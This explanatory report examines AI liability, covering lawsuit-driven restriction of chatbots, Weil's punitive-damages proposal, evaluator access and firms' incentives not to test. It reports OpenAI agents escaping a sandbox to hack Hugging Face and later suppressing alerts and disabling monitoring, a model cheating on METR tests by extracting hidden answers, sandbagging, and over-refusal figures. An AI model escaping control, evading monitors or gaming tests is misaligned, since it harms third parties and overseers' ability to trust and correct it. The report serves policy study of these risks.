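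Some teenagers may never have left Character.AI. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that users could easily sign up with a false age. Age limits don't keep all children off other chatbots either. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) found that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds had used one, although the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13.

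### Where do refused users go?

Suppose the chatbot in the invented example refuses all teenagers, and 4,000 of the 10,000 move to a service that pushes one user in 200 toward self-harm. That service harms 20 of them, as many as the original chatbot did before the ban. The first firm no longer harms any teenagers itself and has no legal exposure for the harm at the other service.

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared. Some users moved to another platform, exporting their old conversations to rebuild the companion there. Others avoided chatbots altogether, which could be a benefit of the restriction for a user who had become dependent. The review includes no estimate of how common each response is among teenagers.

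A user refused by one model can turn to another. RefusalBench included 15 requests that any careful model should refuse because they sought help with causing biological harm. Eight of the 19 models refused them at least 95% of the time, but three refused only about 1% of the time, including Meta's Llama 3.3, which anyone can download. A person running a model at home may have no company to sue when something goes wrong, and no firm is watching for signs of distress.

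Restrictions affect some users more than others. OpenAI's name filter applied to ChatGPT but not to the interface for software developers, and Anthropic gives selected organizations access to models it withholds from the public. A firm may reasonably trust a hospital or a vetted security researcher more than an anonymous user. These customers can also agree by contract to take on some of the firm's legal risk.

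AI firms can encourage customers to keep filters on by offering them legal protection. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers against copyright suits over its AI tools' output, but only if they keep the built-in safeguards on. A large company might accept the risk of switching off a filter that blocks useful work, but a small one that cannot afford a lawsuit would probably leave it on.

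Weakening features does the most harm to people with the fewest alternatives, such as a patient with no doctor or a teenager who doesn't want to tell a parent. Age checks also restrict adults whom the software mistakes for minors, and adults unwilling to prove their age may have to accept the restricted version or leave. One Reddit user quit a companion app after it asked for a face scan.

Lawsuits can also contribute to the loss of a whole service. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would shut down if it found no suitable buyer. It blamed legal costs in part. But it was in serious trouble even without the lawsuits. It spent about $7 million a month on computing in the first eight months of 2026, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to figures relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files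 for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

### Disasters too large to pay for

Liability may lead a firm to weaken its chatbot's answers about anxiety but have little effect on how it develops its most dangerous capabilities. If Character.AI harmed a teenager, the family could identify the chatbot and produce the conversations. If an AI system helped cause a pandemic, there could be millions of victims, and the company could have almost nothing to pay them.

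The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making firms pay for such risks in advance. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes that would be impossible to compensate. He wants courts to impose punitive damages for smaller accidents that came from the same kind of risk. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) calls these accidents "nearly catastrophic".

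For example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The firm would compensate victims of the accident, but assume it could pay nothing toward the catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million. A court could make the firm bear that cost by setting

punitive damages = expected cost of the catastrophe ÷ chance of the accident

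The extra bill comes to $100 million, on top of the $10 million in compensation. Before releasing the model, the firm would face a 10% chance of the extra bill, an expected cost of $10 million, so it would have a reason to spend up to that much to eliminate the risk of catastrophe.

Weil would also apply strict liability, since current law usually requires proof of negligence (*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*). In a talk at Harvard, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he also proposed requiring developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grow. The insurance matters because punitive damages would not deter a firm that could not pay them.

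One objection is that the award in this example may be unconstitutional, because it is ten times the compensation and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times. The proposal would also punish a firm for harm that never happened, which would be a large change to tort law. Weil believes the law can adapt, and says most objections come from people who doubt that AI could be catastrophic or that his proposal could pass.

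Punitive damages would be hard to calculate because they depend on the estimated chance of catastrophe. If that chance were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the damages would rise from $100 million to $10 billion. Expert estimates of some AI risks differ by at least a factor of 100, and a jury would have no record of past catastrophes to check them against.

Firms might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one. For instance, a developer could block a website its agents keep attacking but leave them just as likely to attack others. Weil accepts this concern and would award these damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. This limit helps in principle, but the court would have to estimate another uncertain quantity.

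Writing for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil concedes two further limits of liability. If one lab's progress pushes its rivals to hurry, liability can't sensibly make that lab pay for the harm the rivals cause. And if a catastrophe is likely to come without smaller accidents first, courts will have no case where they can impose the damages. He still maintains in a separate LawAI commentary that tort law can address very large harms if courts change the rules on damages.

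### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents caused something close to Weil's near miss. They escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The break-in had an identifiable victim and did limited damage, but a more capable system that escaped its developer's control could do far more harm.

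The first suit came from an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, rather than from Hugging Face. On 29 September, the group sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also relies on a state law, in force since January, that stops developers from arguing in their defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" gained access to Hugging Face's systems, which OpenAI could still dispute. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

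A plaintiff may not need to explain what went on inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data. The same reasoning might apply to an agent that breaks into another company's systems, although courts have much less experience judging whether an AI test was careful.

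Neither this suit nor California's, filed in November, would directly test Weil's proposal. The advocacy group wants the court to prevent further hacking by OpenAI's agents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). That order and the remedies California wants would not depend on how much damage a similar escape might do in future. A court order could still reduce the danger by changing how OpenAI tests its agents, even if the company could never pay for a catastrophe.

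OpenAI says that since the break-in it has strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. More than a dozen state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents, so fear of legal action may have contributed. Embarrassment and concern about losing control of its own systems would also have been enough to prompt these changes.

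The safeguards had not solved the problem by early October. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported at that time that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The report came only days after the first suit, too soon to judge whether liability would make the company more careful.

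## Can outside evaluators tell what the model behind a weakened product can do?

A model that refuses to help design a protein may still be able to do it. Outside evaluators, such as academics, nonprofits and government institutes, therefore have to work out whether a model failed a task because it lacks the ability or because of the restrictions around it. If they mistake a weakened feature for the limit of the model, they will underestimate what AI can do.

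### From the model to the app

Suppose a biologist asks a chatbot for help with an experiment on a virus. If the model refuses, it usually still has the virology knowledge it learned in training. A filter or limits on the biologist's account may also block its answers. Or the biologist may have no access to the model at all. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), when the company announced GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it first offered the model only to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, so other outsiders could not test it.

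Firms restrict biology answers mainly to prevent misuse, but a filter added to reduce liability would hide a capability just as well. Outside evaluators often struggle to tell which restriction stopped an answer. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, note that a filter may have caught the question, the model may have declined it, or the app may have cut off the reply.

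LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* distinguished tasks blocked by a filter from tasks refused by the model. Fourteen experts adapted 61 routine research tasks from published studies, and the company ran them through 16 combinations of models and supporting software. With GPT-5.5, the filter on OpenAI's developer interface blocked 40% of the tasks, while the model refused 4%. Attributing every refusal to the model would have overstated its refusal rate roughly tenfold.

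The software developer Simon Willison (2024) noted on his blog that the filter on Brian Hood's name affected only the ChatGPT app. Someone testing the app might therefore have concluded that the model could not discuss Hood. A researcher using the developer interface would not have encountered the filter, and might have told the public that ChatGPT had no such restriction.

| Who is testing | What they usually reach | What they might wrongly conclude |
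|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | The app, with all its restrictions | The model can't do what the app won't do |
| Paying developer | The model through the developer interface, often behind a filter | The filter's refusals are the model's own, or the app behaves the same way |
| Contracted tester | A version from before release, with some safeguards off | The remaining refusals show a lack of ability |
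| Government institute | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | A low score after a short test shows the model's limit |

### Why a refusal is not evidence of inability

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. It includes writing clear instructions, supplying tools such as web search, allowing several attempts and giving the model enough computing time. Without good elicitation, a low score shows only that the model did not do the task under the conditions tested.

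A refusal is even less informative, because the safeguard behind it may fail or be missing from another version of the model. To estimate how dangerous a model could be, an evaluator needs to know what it would do without that safeguard.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. One of its tests asks about laboratory work on especially dangerous human pathogens. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost nothing. Two other models scored higher on the questions they answered, but GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the test and Anthropic's Opus 4 refused over 90%. If an evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers, then

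overall score = share of questions answered × score on those questions

If refusals counted as wrong answers, Opus 4 would have scored below 10% even if every answer it gave was right, and would have seemed to have almost no knowledge of the subject. GPT-5.4 could have scored at most 65%. Leaving out the refused questions is fairer, but the few that Opus 4 answered may have been easier than the rest, so its higher score doesn't prove that it had more knowledge of the subject than GPT-5.5.

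Refusals are also hard to count. Some of GPT-5.5's answers opened with a refusal but then supplied much of the solution. In one of SecureBio's protein-design tasks, every attempt included a refusal, yet the model still earned marks, which an evaluator who recorded each refusal as a failure would have missed.

### What do firms give outside testers?

OpenAI switched off its biology filter for SecureBio, which made some results much clearer. GPT-5.5 refused no questions on a test of practical virology and outscored every human expert who had taken it. But OpenAI left the model's trained refusals in place, and it refused so often in the protein-design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining answers.

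With the filter off, SecureBio also could not judge how safely the finished product would behave. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.4, but the GPT-5.4 results included the effect of a filter. An evaluator needs one version of a model to measure its abilities and another to measure its safeguards.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, got deeper access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. A chain of thought can help an evaluator tell whether a model refused a task or was unable to do it.

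Even so, METR could not determine how capable the model was. It tried to estimate the length of software task the model could complete half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need. But GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It judged, partly from other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

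A model can also hold back during a test without any decision by the firm, which evaluators call sandbagging.

Some evaluators can test models that the public may never use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and described how they used and monitored the models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made themselves very hard to stop. No test of a public chatbot could have supported that conclusion. METR ran a second exercise from August to October.

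The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests unreleased models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers frequently supplied models with "reduced or removed safeguards", according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The center can test in classified settings, which suits work on weapons but makes it harder for the public to learn the results.

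This kind of access is still uncommon. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Developers that allow more usually negotiate a private contract and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Evaluators also often have little time. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI institute and Apollo Research, an independent tester, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

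Firms have some good reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues point out that detailed access can reveal how a company designed its model, and that a dishonest evaluator could misuse a version that doesn't refuse requests. They think firms can manage most of these risks with the controls that other industries use for auditors, such as temporary accounts and supervised document rooms.

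Evaluators who get more access may be less free to publish what they find. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information. The companies in the spring exercise could not veto the joint report, but they could remove confidential details about themselves or drop out without anyone announcing it. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its judgment.

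Evaluators don't need an agreement with the developer to test models that anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of particular models or groups of models. Twelve were done in partnership with the developer, and the other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers that publish their models for download.

### Contracts that discourage testing

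Researchers who have no agreement with an AI firm may break its rules if they test for capabilities that its product withholds. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect in October 2025, prohibited "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Both bans remain in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November. The newer policy also permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", but this appears in a section about training rival models. A researcher can probably give ChatGPT a medical exam and publish the score, but testing whether the model can do more than its refusals suggest looks much riskier.

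Longpre and colleagues, many of whom test AI systems themselves, knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted material. In its terms, the company warned users whose infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You". Meta's license for Llama 2 allowed the company to withdraw the model from anyone who used its output in intellectual property litigation.

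These copyright terms show how a firm's fear of lawsuits can directly restrict outside testing. A company can reduce its legal risk by preventing its product from copying protected work, but it can also try to stop outsiders from documenting the copying.

Outside evaluators risk being sued as well as losing their accounts. A US computer crime law allows companies to sue people who access a computer without authorization, and a copyright law allows suits over bypassing technical locks. Longpre and colleagues say it is uncertain how these laws apply to testing AI models. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case and alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

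The paper therefore proposes that AI firms adopt two kinds of safe harbor, a rule that protects people who meet stated conditions:

- **Legal:** the firm promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its policy on reporting flaws.
- **Technical:** the firm tries not to suspend their accounts, and provides an independent review or a transparent appeal when it does.

Researchers would have to protect users' privacy, avoid disrupting the service and report flaws promptly. They would usually wait about 90 days before publishing details of a flaw. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers, so that firms could not simply favor friendly ones.

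One objection is that a criminal could claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what the person did, which a court could examine afterwards, and that anyone who broke the conditions would lose it. The legal promise would protect researchers well from lawsuits by the company, but not from prosecutors or injured third parties. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a firm may have to decide within minutes whether an account belongs to a researcher or an attacker. Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbors for testing, provided they are narrow enough that someone is still liable for any harm.

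Firms have adopted only parts of the proposal. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research", though the scope remained unclear. Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, allowed deliberate attacks on its developer interface if researchers reported the results properly, but made no explicit legal promise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still described none of the seven developers in the original study as offering comprehensive protection.

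OpenAI has launched a public program that invites reports of safety problems in its products, including some that are not ordinary security flaws. The program gives outsiders a permitted way to report a dangerous answer, but it is less useful for showing that a product is needlessly weak.

### What do current rules require?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed rules on elicitation. Firms can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to the few that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Those that sign must use state-of-the-art elicitation and draw out at least as much capability as people likely to misuse the model could. They must also give their testing teams enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

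The code also generally requires independent outside testing before release. A firm is exempt if its model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if the firm searches properly but can't find qualified evaluators. Evaluators should have suitable access, which can include the version with the fewest safeguards. The code gives 20 business days as reasonable for most tests, and SecureBio and the testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had far less time than that.

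After release, firms must give selected independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. Firms may not sue or suspend these evaluators for testing or publishing if the evaluators follow certain rules. Firms can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. This comes close to the safe harbor Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it covers only evaluators the firm has accepted.

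American rules have focused on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules on frameworks but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Neither law requires a firm to let outsiders test a version of its model with fewer refusals.

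Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The audits may reveal little about withheld capabilities, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures without testing a model.

Under a voluntary agreement with the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters (December 2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the firms may choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

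### Which evaluators would a weakened product mislead?

Weakening a product to avoid lawsuits could badly mislead people who test only that product about what the underlying model can do. It should mislead METR or a government institute much less, because they can often test a version without the same restrictions. A firm that fears being sued over its chatbot's answers has little reason to weaken a version that only a few testers will use under contract.

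However, evaluators with deep access mostly study biological weapons, hacking and loss of human control. Fear of lawsuits is more likely to affect how a chatbot interprets a blood test, identifies a face or talks to a lonely teenager. Outsiders who study those features usually have only the app or the developer interface to go on, unless the firm explains what it has held back. In 2023, for example, OpenAI disclosed that it had steered its model to refuse almost all requests to identify people. Someone who saw only the refusals could have concluded that the model could not recognize anyone.

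Public tests could also show a decline when a model has improved. Suppose one version of a chatbot answers every question about blood tests and gets 70% right. The next version would get 85% right, but after a large verdict the firm makes it refuse half the questions. If an evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers, the score falls to 42.5%. Evaluators can avoid this mistake without special access by reporting refusals separately from wrong answers, but they still would not know how well the model could have answered the questions it refused.

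## Does fear of lawsuits discourage firms from testing for risks and recording them?

Much of what outsiders know about a restricted model comes from tests its maker ran, and plaintiffs can use those tests against the maker in court. Suppose a safety team finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in long conversations. A researcher describes the problem in an email, and the firm launches anyway. When an injured user sues, the plaintiff's lawyers obtain the email in discovery. A jury may decide that a reasonable firm would have fixed the fault, and award punitive damages because the firm knew about it. If nobody had run the test, the plaintiff would have had less evidence.

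A firm that expects this can test less, write less down, or route research through its lawyers, hoping to keep it confidential. But *The 6D effect*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that a single email warning of a danger can make a company much more cautious, because ignoring the warning becomes so risky. The essay adds that companies tend to avoid discussing risks in writing.

### When is it cheaper not to know?

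In an invented example, a chatbot has a 20% chance of containing a hidden flaw. The flaw would do $50 million of harm, for which the victims would recover $10 million. Fixing it would cost the firm $15 million, mostly in lost users. If the firm found the flaw and left it alone, a jury would add $30 million in punitive damages. Leaving out the price of the test itself, the firm can expect to pay:

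| Choice | Expected cost to the firm | Expected harm to users |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $2m | $10m |
| Test, and fix the flaw if it exists | $3m | $0 |
| Test, but leave the flaw in place | $8m | $10m |

The firm does best by not testing. Without punitive damages, it would lose nothing by running the test, though it still wouldn't pay for the fix. If a court punished the failure to test as severely as it punished knowing about the flaw, not testing would cost $8 million, and the firm would test and fix.

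If the fix cost less than $10 million, the firm would test under either rule. Fear of discovery should therefore matter most for faults that are expensive to correct, such as flattery that keeps users coming back.

### Rules that depend on what the firm knew

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) makes a similar argument about harmful statements by AI models. US law often holds people liable for harmful speech only if they had a guilty state of mind. For example, a public figure suing for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and courts generally look for awareness that the particular statement was false.

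A model has no state of mind, so courts would have to consider the company's. A company may be liable if it knows that its chatbot keeps repeating one false story about a politician and does nothing, but it may not be if it knows only that chatbots sometimes make things up. Developers might therefore try to avoid liability "by not inquiring into what their model says or why".

Correcting the model creates a similar problem. When staff train a model to stop giving a harmful answer, fewer people will see that answer, but the training examples can be evidence that the company knew the model gave it. Complaints can also be evidence of what a company knew. After Brian Hood threatened to sue, OpenAI could no longer say it didn't know about the false bribery story about him.

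Henderson and colleagues identify two limits on this incentive. Correcting a model may count as reasonable care, which protects the company against a negligence claim. Courts may also apply the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The law is unsettled on whether general awareness that models produce false statements would be enough. The article proposes to remove the problem for defamation by basing liability on whether the developer used standard practices to reduce the risk, regardless of its state of mind.

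The argument applies less directly to most of the suits over chatbots and suicide, which allege negligence and defective design. A firm can be liable for negligence over a risk it should have known about, and strict liability doesn't require knowledge. In those cases, ignorance would mainly help a firm avoid punitive damages.

### Meta's lawyers and its researchers

The best evidence that legal fears affect research comes from Meta, and it concerns social media and virtual reality rather than chatbots.

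Meta's internal studies have been costly. In January 2020 it experimented with hiding the number of likes on posts, after research linked fewer likes to worse mental health in some teenagers. Platformer reports that state attorneys general later presented evidence that Meta expected the change to reduce advertising revenue by 1% and declined to make it the default. Meta has long called the study's results inconclusive. In August 2026 it agreed to hide likes from teenagers by default as part of its settlement with the states, which guarantees them about $12.7 billion (Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026)). Meta denied wrongdoing.

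Juries had already found against Meta in two trials that March. A Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay a total of $6 million, and Meta faced a $375 million penalty in New Mexico for misleading users about safety, Northeastern University reported. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* explains that plaintiffs used internal research to argue that Meta's public image did not match what its staff had documented. The research would have done less damage if Meta had made more modest claims about safety.

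Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) that the company controlled what its researchers could learn. He said that researchers on sensitive subjects needed a lawyer's approval at every stage. After his early studies of virtual reality found that 44% of users had experienced some harm in the previous three weeks, Meta allegedly removed questions about psychological harm because the answers were too "risky" for it to know. He also alleged that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them, and that it told him to erase evidence of sexual demands on underage users in Germany.

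These restrictions could make products less safe even if no evidence reached a court. Sattizahn said that a Meta team had investigated the use of the company's smart glasses in the 2025 New Orleans terrorist attack, but that internal rules stopped the team from sharing information with the glasses' designers.

Sattizahn and another former researcher said Meta's lawyers feared that written records could create liability, according to a news story reposted by techyes. Meta's spokesperson accused the whistleblowers of choosing examples to suit a false story, and said the company had allowed almost 180 virtual reality studies of social issues, some of them about young people's safety. The number of studies isn't evidence against the claim that lawyers changed the research questions. But Sattizahn's claims about virtual reality remain allegations, and he also blamed Meta's pursuit of user engagement.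 Fear of bad publicity is another possible motive, because Platformer dates Meta's sharp cutback in research to the months after former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal documents in 2021.

Four internal Meta documents from 2022 and 2023 show the motive more clearly. In the District of Columbia's lawsuit over harm to teenagers, Judge Yvonne Williams examined messages in which Meta researchers recounted their lawyers' advice. According to D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, the lawyers advised researchers to remove material showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it. The lawyers also tried to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the risk from lawsuits. Meta did not dispute that the messages were genuine but said that "no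 research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*).

In October 2025 Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents, finding probable cause to believe that it had used its lawyers' advice to further a crime, fraud or other misconduct. She stressed that she was not deciding whether it had done so. In January 2026 two California courts reached the opposite conclusion about the same documents. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, two business groups supporting Meta, say in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) that the federal court had sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had not considered, and found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The D.C. Court of Appeals left Williams's order in place in July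 (MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026)).

The courts disagree about whether the advice was misconduct. Either way, the messages are strong evidence that legal exposure affected what a large technology company studied and wrote down.

### When a firm flags a dangerous user

AI firms also learn about risks by monitoring conversations. On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province's suit alleges that OpenAI had flagged related ChatGPT conversations but did not warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). Survivors allege that the company made a "conscious decision" not to alert the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). By early September, 30 new suits over the shooting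 had brought the number of consumer-harm cases against OpenAI to more than 50 (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026).

Some of the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to call the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI asked federal courts on 7 December to dismiss the suits, arguing that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn about a patient's threats.

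OpenAI's defence in the Florida State University case is that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That defence is much harder to make when the company has flagged the user's conversations. If courts held firms responsible only for users they had flagged, a firm could reduce its legal exposure by monitoring less. A firm might also report far more people to the police, including many who were only venting or writing fiction.

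Records of conversations can also help the defence. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused the Tumbler Ridge shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. A few days before the company made that argument, a judge had rejected its request to keep all of the chat logs sealed.

### Failing to test can also lose a case

A firm that never looks for obvious dangers may be negligent for that reason alone. Ryan Calo, who doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers, told Axios that negligence law can still push them toward stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. The leading developers publish safety tests when they release new models, so a rival that skipped them would have trouble convincing a jury that it had been careful.

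Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight state suits filed against OpenAI in October 2026 cite whistleblowers and other internal critics as proof that the company should have known its products were dangerous, and also accuse it of rushing out models without enough safety testing. Iowa added a separate claim over how the company tested autonomous agents. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the claims about internal warnings and inadequate testing both succeed, OpenAI could not protect itself simply by learning less about its products' risks.

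*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses examples from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation lowers the legal exposure of responsible developers. That is plausible for a firm that fixes the problems it finds. But the aircraft makers that destroyed old records and avoided joint research evidently expected documents to do them more harm than good.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require firms to put some risks in writing, through safety frameworks and incident reports. But these laws focus on catastrophic risks, so they would rarely make a firm study whether its chatbot leaves lonely teenagers more isolated.

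### What can a firm keep out of court?

US law has a rule meant to stop lawsuits from discouraging repairs. In federal court, a plaintiff can't use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the maker was careless or that the product was defective. The plaintiff can still get records of the improvement in discovery and use them for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was possible if the firm denies it. The rule covers only changes made after the plaintiff's own injury, so a safeguard that OpenAI added in 2025 could be evidence in a suit by someone hurt in 2026. Many courts exclude only evidence of the repair itself and let the jury see the investigation that found the fault.

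California's version of the rule excluding evidence of later repairs is weaker. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's highest court held that the rule does not apply to strict liability, a central claim in many of the suits against OpenAI. The court thought a mass producer would not risk many more lawsuits by leaving a defect in place just to deny one plaintiff some evidence. The long pauses in new medical devices during litigation suggest that the court may have been too confident.

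Lawyer–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the facts discussed in them, so copying a lawyer into an email about a failed safety test does not make the result secret. A test that lawyers commission to prepare for a lawsuit has more protection, but keeping it confidential may mean few engineers see it. The firm also generally can't show the jury the favorable parts of privileged research and withhold the rest.

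The state court in Los Angeles that ruled for Meta held that privilege covers advice about the direction of future research, provided that nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. If a lawyer persuades a team not to study a question, the team produces no findings that could be destroyed or concealed. The plaintiff could point out that the company never studied the question, but could not find out what its lawyers had said about it. Privilege therefore gives firms a fairly safe way to avoid learning about a risk.

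The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice argue that lawyers must be able to give routine advice about risky documents. They cite a guide for company lawyers on avoiding the "Internal Document from Hell", which warns that an employee who writes "this is negligence", even in notes, can give the other side strong evidence against the company. Such advice can make documents more accurate by discouraging engineers from guessing about the law, but it can also teach them not to write down serious concerns.

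A privilege for self-critical analysis would let a firm withhold frank assessments of its own failures in a lawsuit, though not the underlying facts. It grew out of a 1970 federal ruling that protected a hospital's reviews of its doctors' work, but many courts have since rejected it or kept it narrow. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to apply it to routine safety reviews done before an accident, because companies have many other reasons to conduct them. A broader privilege might make AI firms more willing to study their products, but it could also have kept some of Meta's research from the juries.

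### How strong is the evidence for AI firms?

No public document appears to show an AI developer cancelling or weakening a test of its chatbot because of legal advice. Meta is now a major AI developer, and its messages come closest, but they concern its social media research. The National CIO Review reports concern that AI firms will face the same pressure as they study how their models behave, but this is a prediction and doesn't show that firms have cut back on that research.

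AI firms have also kept publishing unflattering results. In October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A company determined to avoid damaging knowledge would hardly have made this estimate, let alone published it. But outsiders cannot tell which other questions the company chose not to study.

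A firm that keeps research to itself may do so for reasons other than fear of lawsuits. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists some, including the time it takes to publish and the danger that someone will misuse the findings.

The suits against OpenAI could produce better evidence. Discovery may show whether researchers proposed studies that the company rejected, and whether they stopped writing about certain risks. But if lawyers advised against a study, legal privilege will probably keep the lawyers' reasons confidential.

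## Which liability rules would avoid both weak products and careless ones?

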